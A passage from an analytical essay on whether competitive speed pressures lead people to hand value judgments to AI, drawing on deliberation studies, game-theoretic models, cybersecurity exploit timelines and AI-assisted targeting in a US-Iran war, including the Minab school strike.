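Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied a question that depends on values. In two experiments with 879 participants, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities, and their choices affected where a real $7,200 went. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without it. Participants still preferred having it, often because they felt it included everyone, but the transcripts showed that participation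 was no more equal with it.

The facilitators did change where the money went. In the second experiment, groups using one of the AI facilitators gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, and groups using another gave 3.8 points less. Nobody had told the facilitators to oppose this charity. The transcripts suggest that they summarised and repeated unusual proposals, which gave one member's suggestion more weight. Parisi and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, so a new experiment should test the size of the shift before anyone relies on it. Unaided groups also have biases, such as following whoever speaks first, but a facilitator that many groups use could push all of them in the same direction.

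AI advice can carry values into decisions that people still make themselves, which *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) calls "implicit value transmission". A model's training and its developer's design choices give it a tendency to favor some outcomes over others, and users who take its output as neutral information may adopt this tendency without noticing. If many people consult similar models, their decisions may also become more alike than their own values would make them. The paper offers an argument rather than new data, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how often people rely on AI to this extent. It also lists conditions that could weaken the effect, including greater diversity among models and users who check the advice against other sources.

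*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related objection to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to remain opposed. The designers also make a value judgment when they choose agreement as the target. Tessler and colleagues accept that the method of combining rankings matters, and suggest that designers could adjust it to give minorities more weight. In their experiments, the machine at first represented majorities and minorities roughly in proportion to their size, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism.

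When AI assists, people still make the final choice, so their verdicts still change what happens, but it is less clear how far the AI has shaped that choice. An organisation could measure this by giving the same question to several groups, some with differently built AI facilitators and some with none, and comparing their decisions. It could also use AI to make agreement harder. Summers proposes an AI "red team" that would continuously challenge targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. A warning about the ceasefire talks might help a commander more than a faster summary would.

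### Predicting what people would decide

The Habermas Machine predicts how participants would vote, but uses the predictions only to choose which drafts to put to a vote. An organisation with less time could act on the predictions and ask people only occasionally. If the predictions were good, this would save almost all of the time spent asking people.

The evidence on whether a language model can predict a particular person's answers is discouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy as one minus the error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The predictions averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 when the model had no personal information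 and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was only about 0.20, and the researchers also found distortions, including ideological bias.

A model can therefore get a high accuracy score while capturing little about the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached the same conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models often predicted what people in general would answer. This is a serious fault on value questions, where people often deliberate because some of them disagree with the typical answer.

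The problem persists in newer models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81 on the study's overall measure, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for the same people's real answers. These results do not support replacing a human sample with AI.

Checking a sample can correct some of these errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers can combine many AI predictions with a smaller number of real answers. Suppose the AI predicts that reviewers would approve 72 per cent of the agency's 2,800 reversible cases. In the random sample of 120, it predicts 84 approvals but reviewers approve only 78, a difference of five percentage points. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of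 67 per cent for all 2,800. Under stated assumptions, this method gives an unbiased average even if the AI's predictions are poor, though the estimate is then less precise.

However, it corrects only the average. The agency learns that the AI would approve about 140 cases too many, but not which ones, and each applicant needs a decision on their own case. The agency would need to know how reliable the predictions are for each type of case before acting on them. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a check with at least 500 pairs of AI and human answers, including at least 50 for each condition, which here means each type of case. At 120 a day, the agency would have 500 pairs within five working days, but it would need about 42 working days to collect 50 pairs for a type that makes up 1 per cent of cases. *Rectification Difficulty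 and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends directing scarce human answers to the questions where they add the most information, which would shorten the wait for difficult types. Even so, the agency would never collect 50 pairs for a type of case that comes up once a decade.

The people being predicted could also check the results themselves. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, AI agents interview users and then debate on their behalf. Users can correct anything an agent has said for them, which can change the outcome at any time, and a weekly email suggests something to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but the models seem to have partly supplied their own views. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared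 with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic, though the interview figure comes from only 33 opinions. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words.

### A mathematical case against full automation

Iakovlev gives a different reason to keep some decisions with people. In his model, a decision-maker depends on information from someone who wants a favourable result whatever the truth is, such as a bank under audit or an applicant for insurance. A fixed rule, which he interprets as an algorithm, decides a share *χ* of the cases, and a human decides the rest after working out what that person's message implies. Iakovlev compares arrangements by their guarantee, the worst result the decision-maker can get when everyone acts in their own interest.

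Under full automation (*χ* = 1), the decision-maker may do no better than if it had never asked applicants anything. If one answer leads to a better result for applicants than the others, they all give that answer. If all answers lead to equally good results, applicants have no reason to tell the truth and may answer at random.

A human who interprets the answers changes this. Suppose an auditor gives banks a score from 0 to 1. Banks know whether they are strong or weak and always want a higher score. The algorithm decides half the cases, giving 1 to a bank that reports "strong" and 0 to one that reports "weak". Banks will use both answers only if both pay equally well:

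½ × 0 + ½ × (human's score for "weak") = ½ × 1 + ½ × (human's score for "strong")

This holds only if the human gives 1 to banks that report "weak" and 0 to banks that report "strong". The human would do so only if certain that every strong bank reports "weak" and every weak bank reports "strong". In that case, the human can still identify every bank's true condition by reversing its report.

This requires the algorithm to reward the wrong banks, but the resulting harm shrinks as its share of the cases, *χ*, grows. The difference between its two scores has to be (1 − *χ*)/*χ*. If people decided 120 of 2,800 cases and the algorithm decided the other 2,680, a difference of about 0.045 would be enough. Iakovlev therefore concludes that full automation is never optimal in the worst case, although the automated share can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

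The model has limits when applied to value judgments. It leaves out the possibility that all applicants give the same answer, which even human discretion cannot rule out. Its results also concern guaranteed payoffs rather than likely ones. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an insurer gets a payoff of 0.21 with no information and can guarantee about 0.23 by keeping some human discretion. Full automation could give it 0.27 if applicants answered truthfully, so an insurer that trusts its applicants might prefer it.

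The model fits loans, bail and benefits better than military strikes, because the target of a strike doesn't submit answers for assessment. It also requires that the human considers the case and that applicants cannot tell who will decide theirs. Reviewers who approve cases without reading them would not deter manipulation. Sorting by stakes alone would not deter it either, since applicants with routine cases would know that no human would look at them. The random sample would therefore also help deter manipulation, provided that reviewers actually decide the cases in it. But the human in the model has the same goals as the algorithm's owner and contributes only the ability to interpret answers. Iakovlev's result supports occasional human decisions as a defence against manipulation, but an organisation could satisfy it with one human decision in 10,000, which would leave people with very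 little say over values.

### Value questions that stay slow

How well these methods work depends mostly on how often a question recurs and how long a mistake can safely go uncorrected. Rules suit value questions that recur in a recognisable form, such as how to rank patients for kidneys. Provisional decisions suit cases where a later correction would undo most of the harm, such as many refused refunds or deleted posts. AI assistance suits groups that have minutes or hours to decide and whose members already know the subject. Predictions can help estimate what a population thinks on average and choose which cases to show to people, but they can't yet replace anyone's verdict.

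None of these four ways works for Summers's compound. The case is too unusual for a rule to cover it or for there to be 50 comparable decisions. No provisional choice is safe, because a strike ends the talks and waiting may let the commander escape for good. An AI adviser could set out the consequences within seconds, but the people with authority to weigh them must still be available and have time to think. Governments could decide in advance who makes such decisions and what happens if that person cannot be reached. A standing order to hold fire, for example, would leave the decision to a human at the risk of losing the target.

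Deciding on the rules themselves also remains slow when citizens disagree deeply or need time to change their minds. People can postpone some of these decisions until a contest is over, but not the ones that determine how to fight it. When rivals keep creating new situations, the old rules cover fewer cases, so people must either deliberate again or let AI extend the rules.

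## When slower deciders lose to faster ones

Unless delay hurts them, people with a faster rival don't have to choose between fresh deliberation and letting AI extend the old rules. Premise 3 is that in some contests, delay hurts them enough to make them lose. A simple game shows how large the advantage of speed must be before delegating to AI is the better choice. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence about any real contest.

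### A game with two rivals

Two rivals compete for something worth *V*, such as a market or a stretch of territory. Each can have people make its value judgments or delegate them to AI. If both make the same choice, they are equally fast and each expects half of *V*. If only one delegates, it expects the larger share *p* and its rival expects 1 − *p*. Any rival that delegates also suffers harm *e* from value judgments that its own people would have made better.

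If the rival deliberates, an actor gets *V*/2 by deliberating too and *pV* − *e* by delegating. Delegating is better when

(*p* − ½)*V* > *e*

If the rival delegates, the actor gets (1 − *p*)*V* by deliberating and *V*/2 − *e* by delegating, so delegating is better under the same condition. Delegating is therefore dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does, exactly when (*p* − ½)*V* exceeds *e*.

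Let *V* be 100, *e* be 10 and *p* be 0.7. The advantage of speed is then worth 20, twice the loss from the bad judgments. Each cell of the table gives the actor's own payoff first.

| | Rival deliberates | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Actor deliberates | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| Actor delegates | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Both sides delegate and each gets 40, although each would have had 50 if both had kept deliberating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The speed advantage disappears once both sides have it, but both are still harmed by the bad judgments.

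At *p* = 0.55 the advantage is worth only 5. A lone delegator gets 45, which is less than the 50 it would get by deliberating and no more than its slower rival gets, so there is no pressure to delegate. With these values of *V* and *e*, a lone delegator does better than it would by deliberating when *p* is above 0.6.

Higher stakes can also make the advantage larger than *e*. If *V* rises to 300 and *e* stays at 10, even *p* = 0.55 gives an advantage of 15. But *e* may grow with the stakes, since a bad judgment usually does more harm in a war than in a sales campaign. If *e* is always 10 per cent of *V*, the tipping point stays at *p* = 0.6 however high the stakes are.

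The game assumes that the rivals meet only once. If they may meet again, each can threaten to delegate in every later round if the other delegates first. Delegating then gains 10 now and loses 10 in each later round, so the threat works if, after every round, the chance of another is at least one half. The threat also requires each side to see what the other is doing. That is difficult when humans approve decisions in name only, because a rival may see that an officer signs every order without knowing whether the officer decides anything.

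Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds a similar structure among ordinary users of AI. Each user saves effort by accepting the AI's answers unchecked, but together they lower the standards of knowledge they all rely on. Hila argues that communication and institutional norms can prevent this by committing users to checking.

### When other people bear the cost

A delegator has a selfish reason to count only the part of *e* that it bears. A bank whose AI refuses too many loans loses some good customers, but the refused applicants may suffer most of the harm. If outsiders bear 6 of the 10, the delegator compares its advantage with only the remaining 4, so *p* = 0.55 is now enough. A lone delegator then gets 51 instead of 50. If both delegate, each gets 46 and outsiders lose 12.

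If outsiders bear all the losses from the rivals' mistakes, each rival gets 50 whether both deliberate or both delegate. The rivals then have no selfish reason to agree on restraint, even though outsiders lose 20 when both delegate. Competitors are therefore least likely to reach an agreement on their own when their mistakes hurt only other people.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a case in which the harm falls partly on rivals, because firms replace workers with AI and the displaced workers then buy less from the whole industry. Each automated task saves the firm *s* but costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. With *N* equal firms, the firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate given by *k*. A firm acting alone automates the fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, but the firms would earn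 most together if each automated only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. This makes *s* 0.7 of the wage and *ℓ* 0.35 of it. As long as some tasks stay with people, two firms automate 1.5 times as much as would be best for them jointly, ten firms 1.9 times as much, and a very large number of firms twice as much. A monopolist automates the amount that is best for its owners, because it bears the whole loss of sales.

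As in the two-player game, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so foreseeing the outcome does not prevent it. Better AI makes the outcome worse, because every firm expects to take market share from the others and these gains cancel out. But the model is about jobs and consumer demand. Nobody in it makes a value judgment, and the result would be the same if AI made every decision exactly as people would have. For premise 3, the paper supports the narrower point that restraint weakens as more competitors share the harm.

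### Selection without calculation

A firm or state may lose to a faster rival even if nobody calculates payoffs. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in 2015 that military and economic competition selects among technologies and the ways of life built on them. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he recalled the saying that technology merely opens a door, and added that competition "forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology until one gains an advantage from it, and then the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

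Selection of this kind depends on who ends up ahead, which lowers the threshold. A lone delegator finishes ahead of its rival when *pV* − *e* exceeds (1 − *p*)*V*, or equivalently when (*p* − ½)*V* exceeds half of *e*. With *V* at 100 and *e* at 10, the threshold is *p* = 0.55. At *p* = 0.58, for example, the delegator gets 48 and its rival 42. The delegator would have had 50 by deliberating, so delegating hurts it, but less than it hurts its rival. If each side draws on its gains for its next contest, the delegator may eventually displace the deliberator. States that care mainly about being stronger than each other would delegate at the same lower threshold.

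Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot the skill. This lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending with a government determined to modernise. Dafoe concludes that Japan could keep its way of life only until Western powers chose to force a different one on it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from invasion. In the game's terms, the sea kept *p* close to one half until steamships raised it.

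The case supports Dafoe's mechanism but also shows that a society can hold out for a very long time when geography protects it. Dafoe describes the case as an unusually clean example, since other societies tend to react to a threat before anyone carries it out. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects examples of premodern societies whose technology took surprising directions and suggests that more paths were viable than people tend to assume, but also asks how much such cases reveal about the modern era. Milner and Solstad provide evidence on the other side in *Technological Change and the International System*, arguing that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion.

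But adopting AI is different from delegating value judgments to it. A state can buy the best targeting software and still have a minister decide which strikes are worth the political damage. By Dafoe's argument, the minister will lose this role only if forces that wait for a minister do noticeably worse than forces that don't. He also says military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

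### Attackers and defenders in computer security

Computer security is a good place to test premise 3, because attackers and defenders both work largely through software. When somebody discloses a flaw in a widely used program, attackers can use the information to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Organisations that use the program need to install a repair, called a patch, before an attacker reaches them. Patching involves a value judgment as well as technical work. A hospital may have to weigh the risk of a break-in against the risk to patients if its records system goes down for an hour.

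An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that however quickly AI finds a flaw and drafts the patch, the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide. In some settings, it says, human review is then "the step that ensures we lose". The article cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from disclosure to the first observed exploit. The mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives the tracker's medians, which fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026.

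Less dramatic figures support the same conclusion. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on this list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. A later Rapid7 figure is the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Defenders are much slower, taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the rating agency Moody's (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

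Delegating their value judgments to AI would not necessarily let defenders catch up. A median of zero means that for at least half of the exploited flaws, somebody had an exploit no later than the day of disclosure. For many of these flaws, defenders had nothing to decide until it was too late. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023. Attackers had used 97 of them as "zero-days", before defenders had a fix, so approving patches faster would not have prevented those first attacks.

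When a patch does exist, the 87 days include much more than deliberation. Staff have to find the affected machines, test the patch and schedule its installation. If managers spent two of those days weighing the disruption of installing it against the risk of waiting, an organisation that delegated that judgment to AI would still take 85 days. The human decision would become the main delay only after the organisation had automated nearly everything else.

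Researchers also disagree about how much attacks have sped up. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 vulnerability entries and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. They found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

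Part of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Companies rarely publish the date of a first attack, and a few very slow cases can dominate an average. In one older study cited by *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, the median time from disclosure to exploit code was 2 days, but the mean was 91. The Zero Day Clock combines sources that date exploits in different ways, and *Certifying Ghosts* cautions that its figures do not prove that AI caused the fall. The increase in the number of flaws is easier to establish than the increase in the speed of attacks. It also creates pressure by straining review capacity, since twice as many flaws can mean twice as many patching decisions for the same managers.

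Some steps in cyberattacks have become faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that in about 9 per cent of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, one group broke in and passed the access to another. The median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Yet the median time that intruders of all kinds remained undetected rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, largely because of long espionage operations. When attackers stay hidden for weeks, defenders have time to deliberate about their response if they detect the intrusion.

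Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, makes a related distinction between tactics and strategy. Network scans are already so fast that AI will hardly improve them, but AI should considerably speed up writing exploits and patches, which takes longer. Strategic and operational decisions are slow because the people with a stake in them want different things and often have not said what they want, so somebody has to find out. Lohn therefore thinks that even delegating these decisions entirely to superhuman machines might not remove the delay.

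Lohn argues this rather than measuring it, and he calls his assessments preliminary. But if he is right, a system that answers a strategic question at once may be skipping part of it. A state that chooses retaliation in a second has not learned whether its allies would support it. It could still win if the contest depends on that second, but it would then also bear more of the cost *e*.

Defenders can often separate urgent decisions from strategic ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for how much a security system should do on its own: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse them, how urgent the action is, whether anyone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to an adversary. Disconnecting an infected laptop is urgent and easy to reverse, while disconnecting a hospital may be just as urgent but could permanently harm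 a patient. People would still write the specification the systems must meet, answer for the results, and be able to stop the process.

Ghanem takes seriously how much machines can do without help. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, the rules prohibited human involvement. The systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. They worked quickly, but their tasks were technical, had clear tests of success, and did not include deciding whose service to interrupt.

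### What a slower decision can gain

Deciding slowly can leave an actor better off if a hasty decision would have done damage. In November 2026, a series of outages disrupted American companies and government agencies. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on patching. Organisations had been urgently fixing a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some systems had not restarted properly. Somebody had used AI to find the flaw the month before, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026).

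This connects only one of the outages to hurried repairs. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that Clayton told Congress the agency's outage came from "routine upgrades" and that nothing indicated a link between the incidents. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to an older defect and said that AI agents had not caused it. None of these accounts describes an AI system deciding to install a patch, so the episode is evidence about the risks of haste in general.

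Whether an organisation should hurry to install a patch depends on both the risk that the patch causes an outage and the risk of a break-in during testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that three days of testing would cut the chance of a $2 million outage from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, saving $40,000 on average. If each day without the patch carries a 0.1 per cent risk of a $10 million break-in, waiting costs about $30,000, and the organisation should test. If the daily risk is 1 per cent, waiting costs about $300,000, and it should install the patch immediately. Faster attacks can therefore justify hurrying for some organisations and not for others.

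Some mistakes take much longer to undo than to make. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows devices. Administrators had to restart machines in a special mode, and many struggled to reach remote ones. Richardson's *Key learnings from the days the digital world stood still* cites an estimate that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies up to $5.4 billion.

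The average loss from errors, *e*, can be misleading when errors are rare and permanent. An average loss of 10 per contest might be a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. A delegator that takes this risk in 50 contests has about a 39 per cent chance of losing 1,000 at least once, and its slower rival could outlast it. But the rival gets 30 instead of 50 in each contest, so after 50 contests it will also have given up 1,000. Deciding slowly helps only actors that can survive falling behind for a while.

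*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates a project that can switch between human and AI control. Human control gave the highest final quality and the lowest volatility, but also the highest running cost. AI control gave the lowest quality, the highest volatility and the lowest running cost, and the policy learned in the simulation fell in between. The simulation shows how an organisation could balance human and AI control if it knew how reliable each was, but it does not establish that people make better decisions, because it assumes that human-assisted work is more reliable.

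Legitimacy and trust can also matter more than speed. If Summers's lawful strike drove allies out of the coalition, the coalition might lose more strength than it had gained by killing the commander. In the game, a delegator whose speed would win it 70 per cent of the prize might get only 55 per cent after its allies left, and delegating would no longer be worthwhile. The slow reform of American kidney allocation produced a rule that doctors and patient groups praised, and a rule that people accept is easier to keep in force.

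These benefits depend on other people noticing how an actor decides, and on the contest lasting long enough for their reaction to matter. Allies may leave within weeks, but a refused borrower may never learn that no person considered the application. In high-speed trading, where microseconds can determine who gets a trade, goodwill comes too late to help. The Cipher Brief's article argues the other side, but only for one class of decisions, and says that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics.

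### Falling behind and expecting to fall behind

Lohn suggests that fear that an adversary will delegate to AI may do more to bring AI into strategic decisions than any advance in AI capabilities. In the two-player game, this fear should make no difference, because whether delegating is the better choice doesn't depend on what the rival does. Fear can still matter in two ways that this simple game leaves out.

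Rivals may overestimate the advantage of speed. Suppose *p* is really 0.55 but both rivals believe it is 0.7. Both delegate, and each gets 40 instead of 50. They split the prize evenly, just as they would if *p* were 0.7, so the outcome gives them no reason to correct their mistake. They might even conclude that delegating saved them from defeat.

Fear that a rival will delegate matters when delegating alone is worse than delegating together. Allies might punish the first state that lets AI choose its targets but tolerate the practice once every state has adopted it. Let *p* be 0.7 again, and suppose delegating lowers an actor's payoff by 25 if it delegates alone but by only 10 if both delegate. Against a rival that deliberates, an actor gets 45 by delegating and 50 by deliberating. Against a rival that delegates, it gets 40 by delegating and 30 by deliberating. Each side does best by copying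 the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. An actor expects to do better by delegating if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will delegate. Two states that would both rather keep deliberating could therefore both delegate because each suspects the other will.

Dafoe also thinks that much of the effect of competition comes from leaders imagining defeat and changing course before it happens. He compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel without crashing an aircraft. But a wind tunnel is useful only because engineers can compare its results with real flights, and leaders' predictions need a similar check. The Cipher Brief's article has data on how fast attackers exploit flaws. On whether rival states will remove people from their decisions, it says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling" on speed.

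Leaders might ask an AI system whether to delegate decisions to AI, and the answer could depend on which system they ask. If they followed its advice, they would be letting an AI decide whether to delegate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In one, written as a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment. Across all the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 47 per cent of the time on average. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98 per cent. Newer models may behave differently.

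The researchers also had a model match 604 strategic risks from AI to six standard games. They told it to include every plausible match, and it found about three games per risk. Someone who calls a real rivalry a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a debatable assumption about what each side stands to gain.

Organisations can partly check whether human judgment is making them lose. After a break-in, a company could find out whether the attacker got in after its software recommended a patch but before a manager approved it. If attackers almost never got in during that delay, the manager's deliberation would not be the reason the company was losing. The company could also stage the same simulated attack against two teams, only one of which needs approval to act. Armed forces have fewer real contests to learn from, so they depend more on exercises, and the people who design an exercise decide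 how fast the simulated enemy is.

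## Militaries: faster targeting and the time left for judgment

The US military has adopted much of the argument from competition as official policy. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders and senior officials an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Seven weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used AI more than in any earlier conflict. The strategy and the war provide some evidence on premise 3, that delay can make an actor lose, and on premise 4, that actors under this pressure delegate their value judgments.

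### The "speed wins" strategy

Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". He tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which he does not define. AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system pursues what people intend, but he could also mean agreement among offices. In either case, he is making a value judgment for his staff about how to weigh speed against caution.

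He also wants them to approach "risk tradeoffs" and "other subjective questions" as if the country were at war. The instruction appears in a passage about obstacles to new technology, such as rules on data sharing, testing, certification and hiring. An engineer who would normally ask for another month of tests now has to justify the delay as if troops were waiting for the system. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not set by statute.

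Seven "pace-setting projects" must report every month on how fast they deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take. One of them develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also asks for figures on how much people use AI and what it contributes to missions, but not on how carefully they review its recommendations. An officer who spends an extra hour on a hard case will lengthen the reported cycle time, and any benefit could show up only in the vaguer measure of mission impact.

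The strategy neither abolishes human approval of strikes nor orders machines to make value judgments. Hegseth himself settled one value question in advance for the whole department. The strategy supports premise 4 only indirectly, if at all, because people who keep the authority to decide may get less time to use it.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object on military grounds to the strategy's requirement that the Pentagon deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Skipping the tests may slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has found out how it fails. They add that military advantage depends more on how widely a force integrates a technology than on who fields it first. The department missed its July deadline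 for demonstrating the seven projects.

### What AI did in the Iran war

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence, identifies possible targets and passes them to commanders. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections by hand (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and provided what The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* calls an additional reasoning layer.

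Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported in March that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

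Finding a missile launcher in an image is a factual task, but ranking the launcher above a command post also requires value judgments about how much each target is worth and how much a risk to civilians should lower a target's rank. Neither account explains who made those judgments.

People approved the strikes. Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No account of the war disputes that people gave approval, but some of the approvals may have been a formality.

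### Eighty-six seconds per target

Summers, in War on the Rocks, calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, which equals the time per decision only if a single team made every decision that day. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly 29 minutes per target. Planners had also prepared some targets earlier, and at least one site had been in American databases for years.

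Other evidence still suggests that time was short. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including checking that each one served the operation's objectives. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays a Bloomberg report that Maven helped them condense much of that work into minutes before the attack on Iran. According to Just Security, 1,000 targets a day is reportedly ten times what the military could process before Maven. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get a tenth of the attention.

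More reviewers could have made up the difference. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. At the 5,000 targets a day that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book on Maven, it would take 625. These people need training and security clearances, and the most sensitive strikes may all have to go to the same few commanders. But the department has three million military and civilian personnel and had been cutting the staff whose job was to protect civilians, so a shortage of a few hundred reviewers reflects its priorities more than any limit imposed by competition.

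### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November. The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials wanted to wait until after the elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Most of what is known about the strike's causes therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

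The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military.

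Some Central Command staff later relied on Maven, an AI system, to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not flag this site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing indicates its software was at fault. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. No one from the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, which map civilian surroundings and look for less dangerous options, reviewed the site before the attack.

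According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the target-development platform did contain alerts, but that for the sake of "expediency" people ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. In Bloomberg's account, staff instead trusted the software too much. Both accounts could be true if the alerts showed that the file was old but not that the building was now a school. Better software might have helped where staff trusted it too much, but acting on the warnings required someone with the time and authority to stop the strike.

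Minab is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it may appear. The military made a factual error about whether the building was a school. Nobody seems to have weighed the children's lives against the military value of the site, and no AI system did so. The value judgment was how much checking to require before a strike, and people made it, at least in effect, when they ordered an attack of that size. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets.

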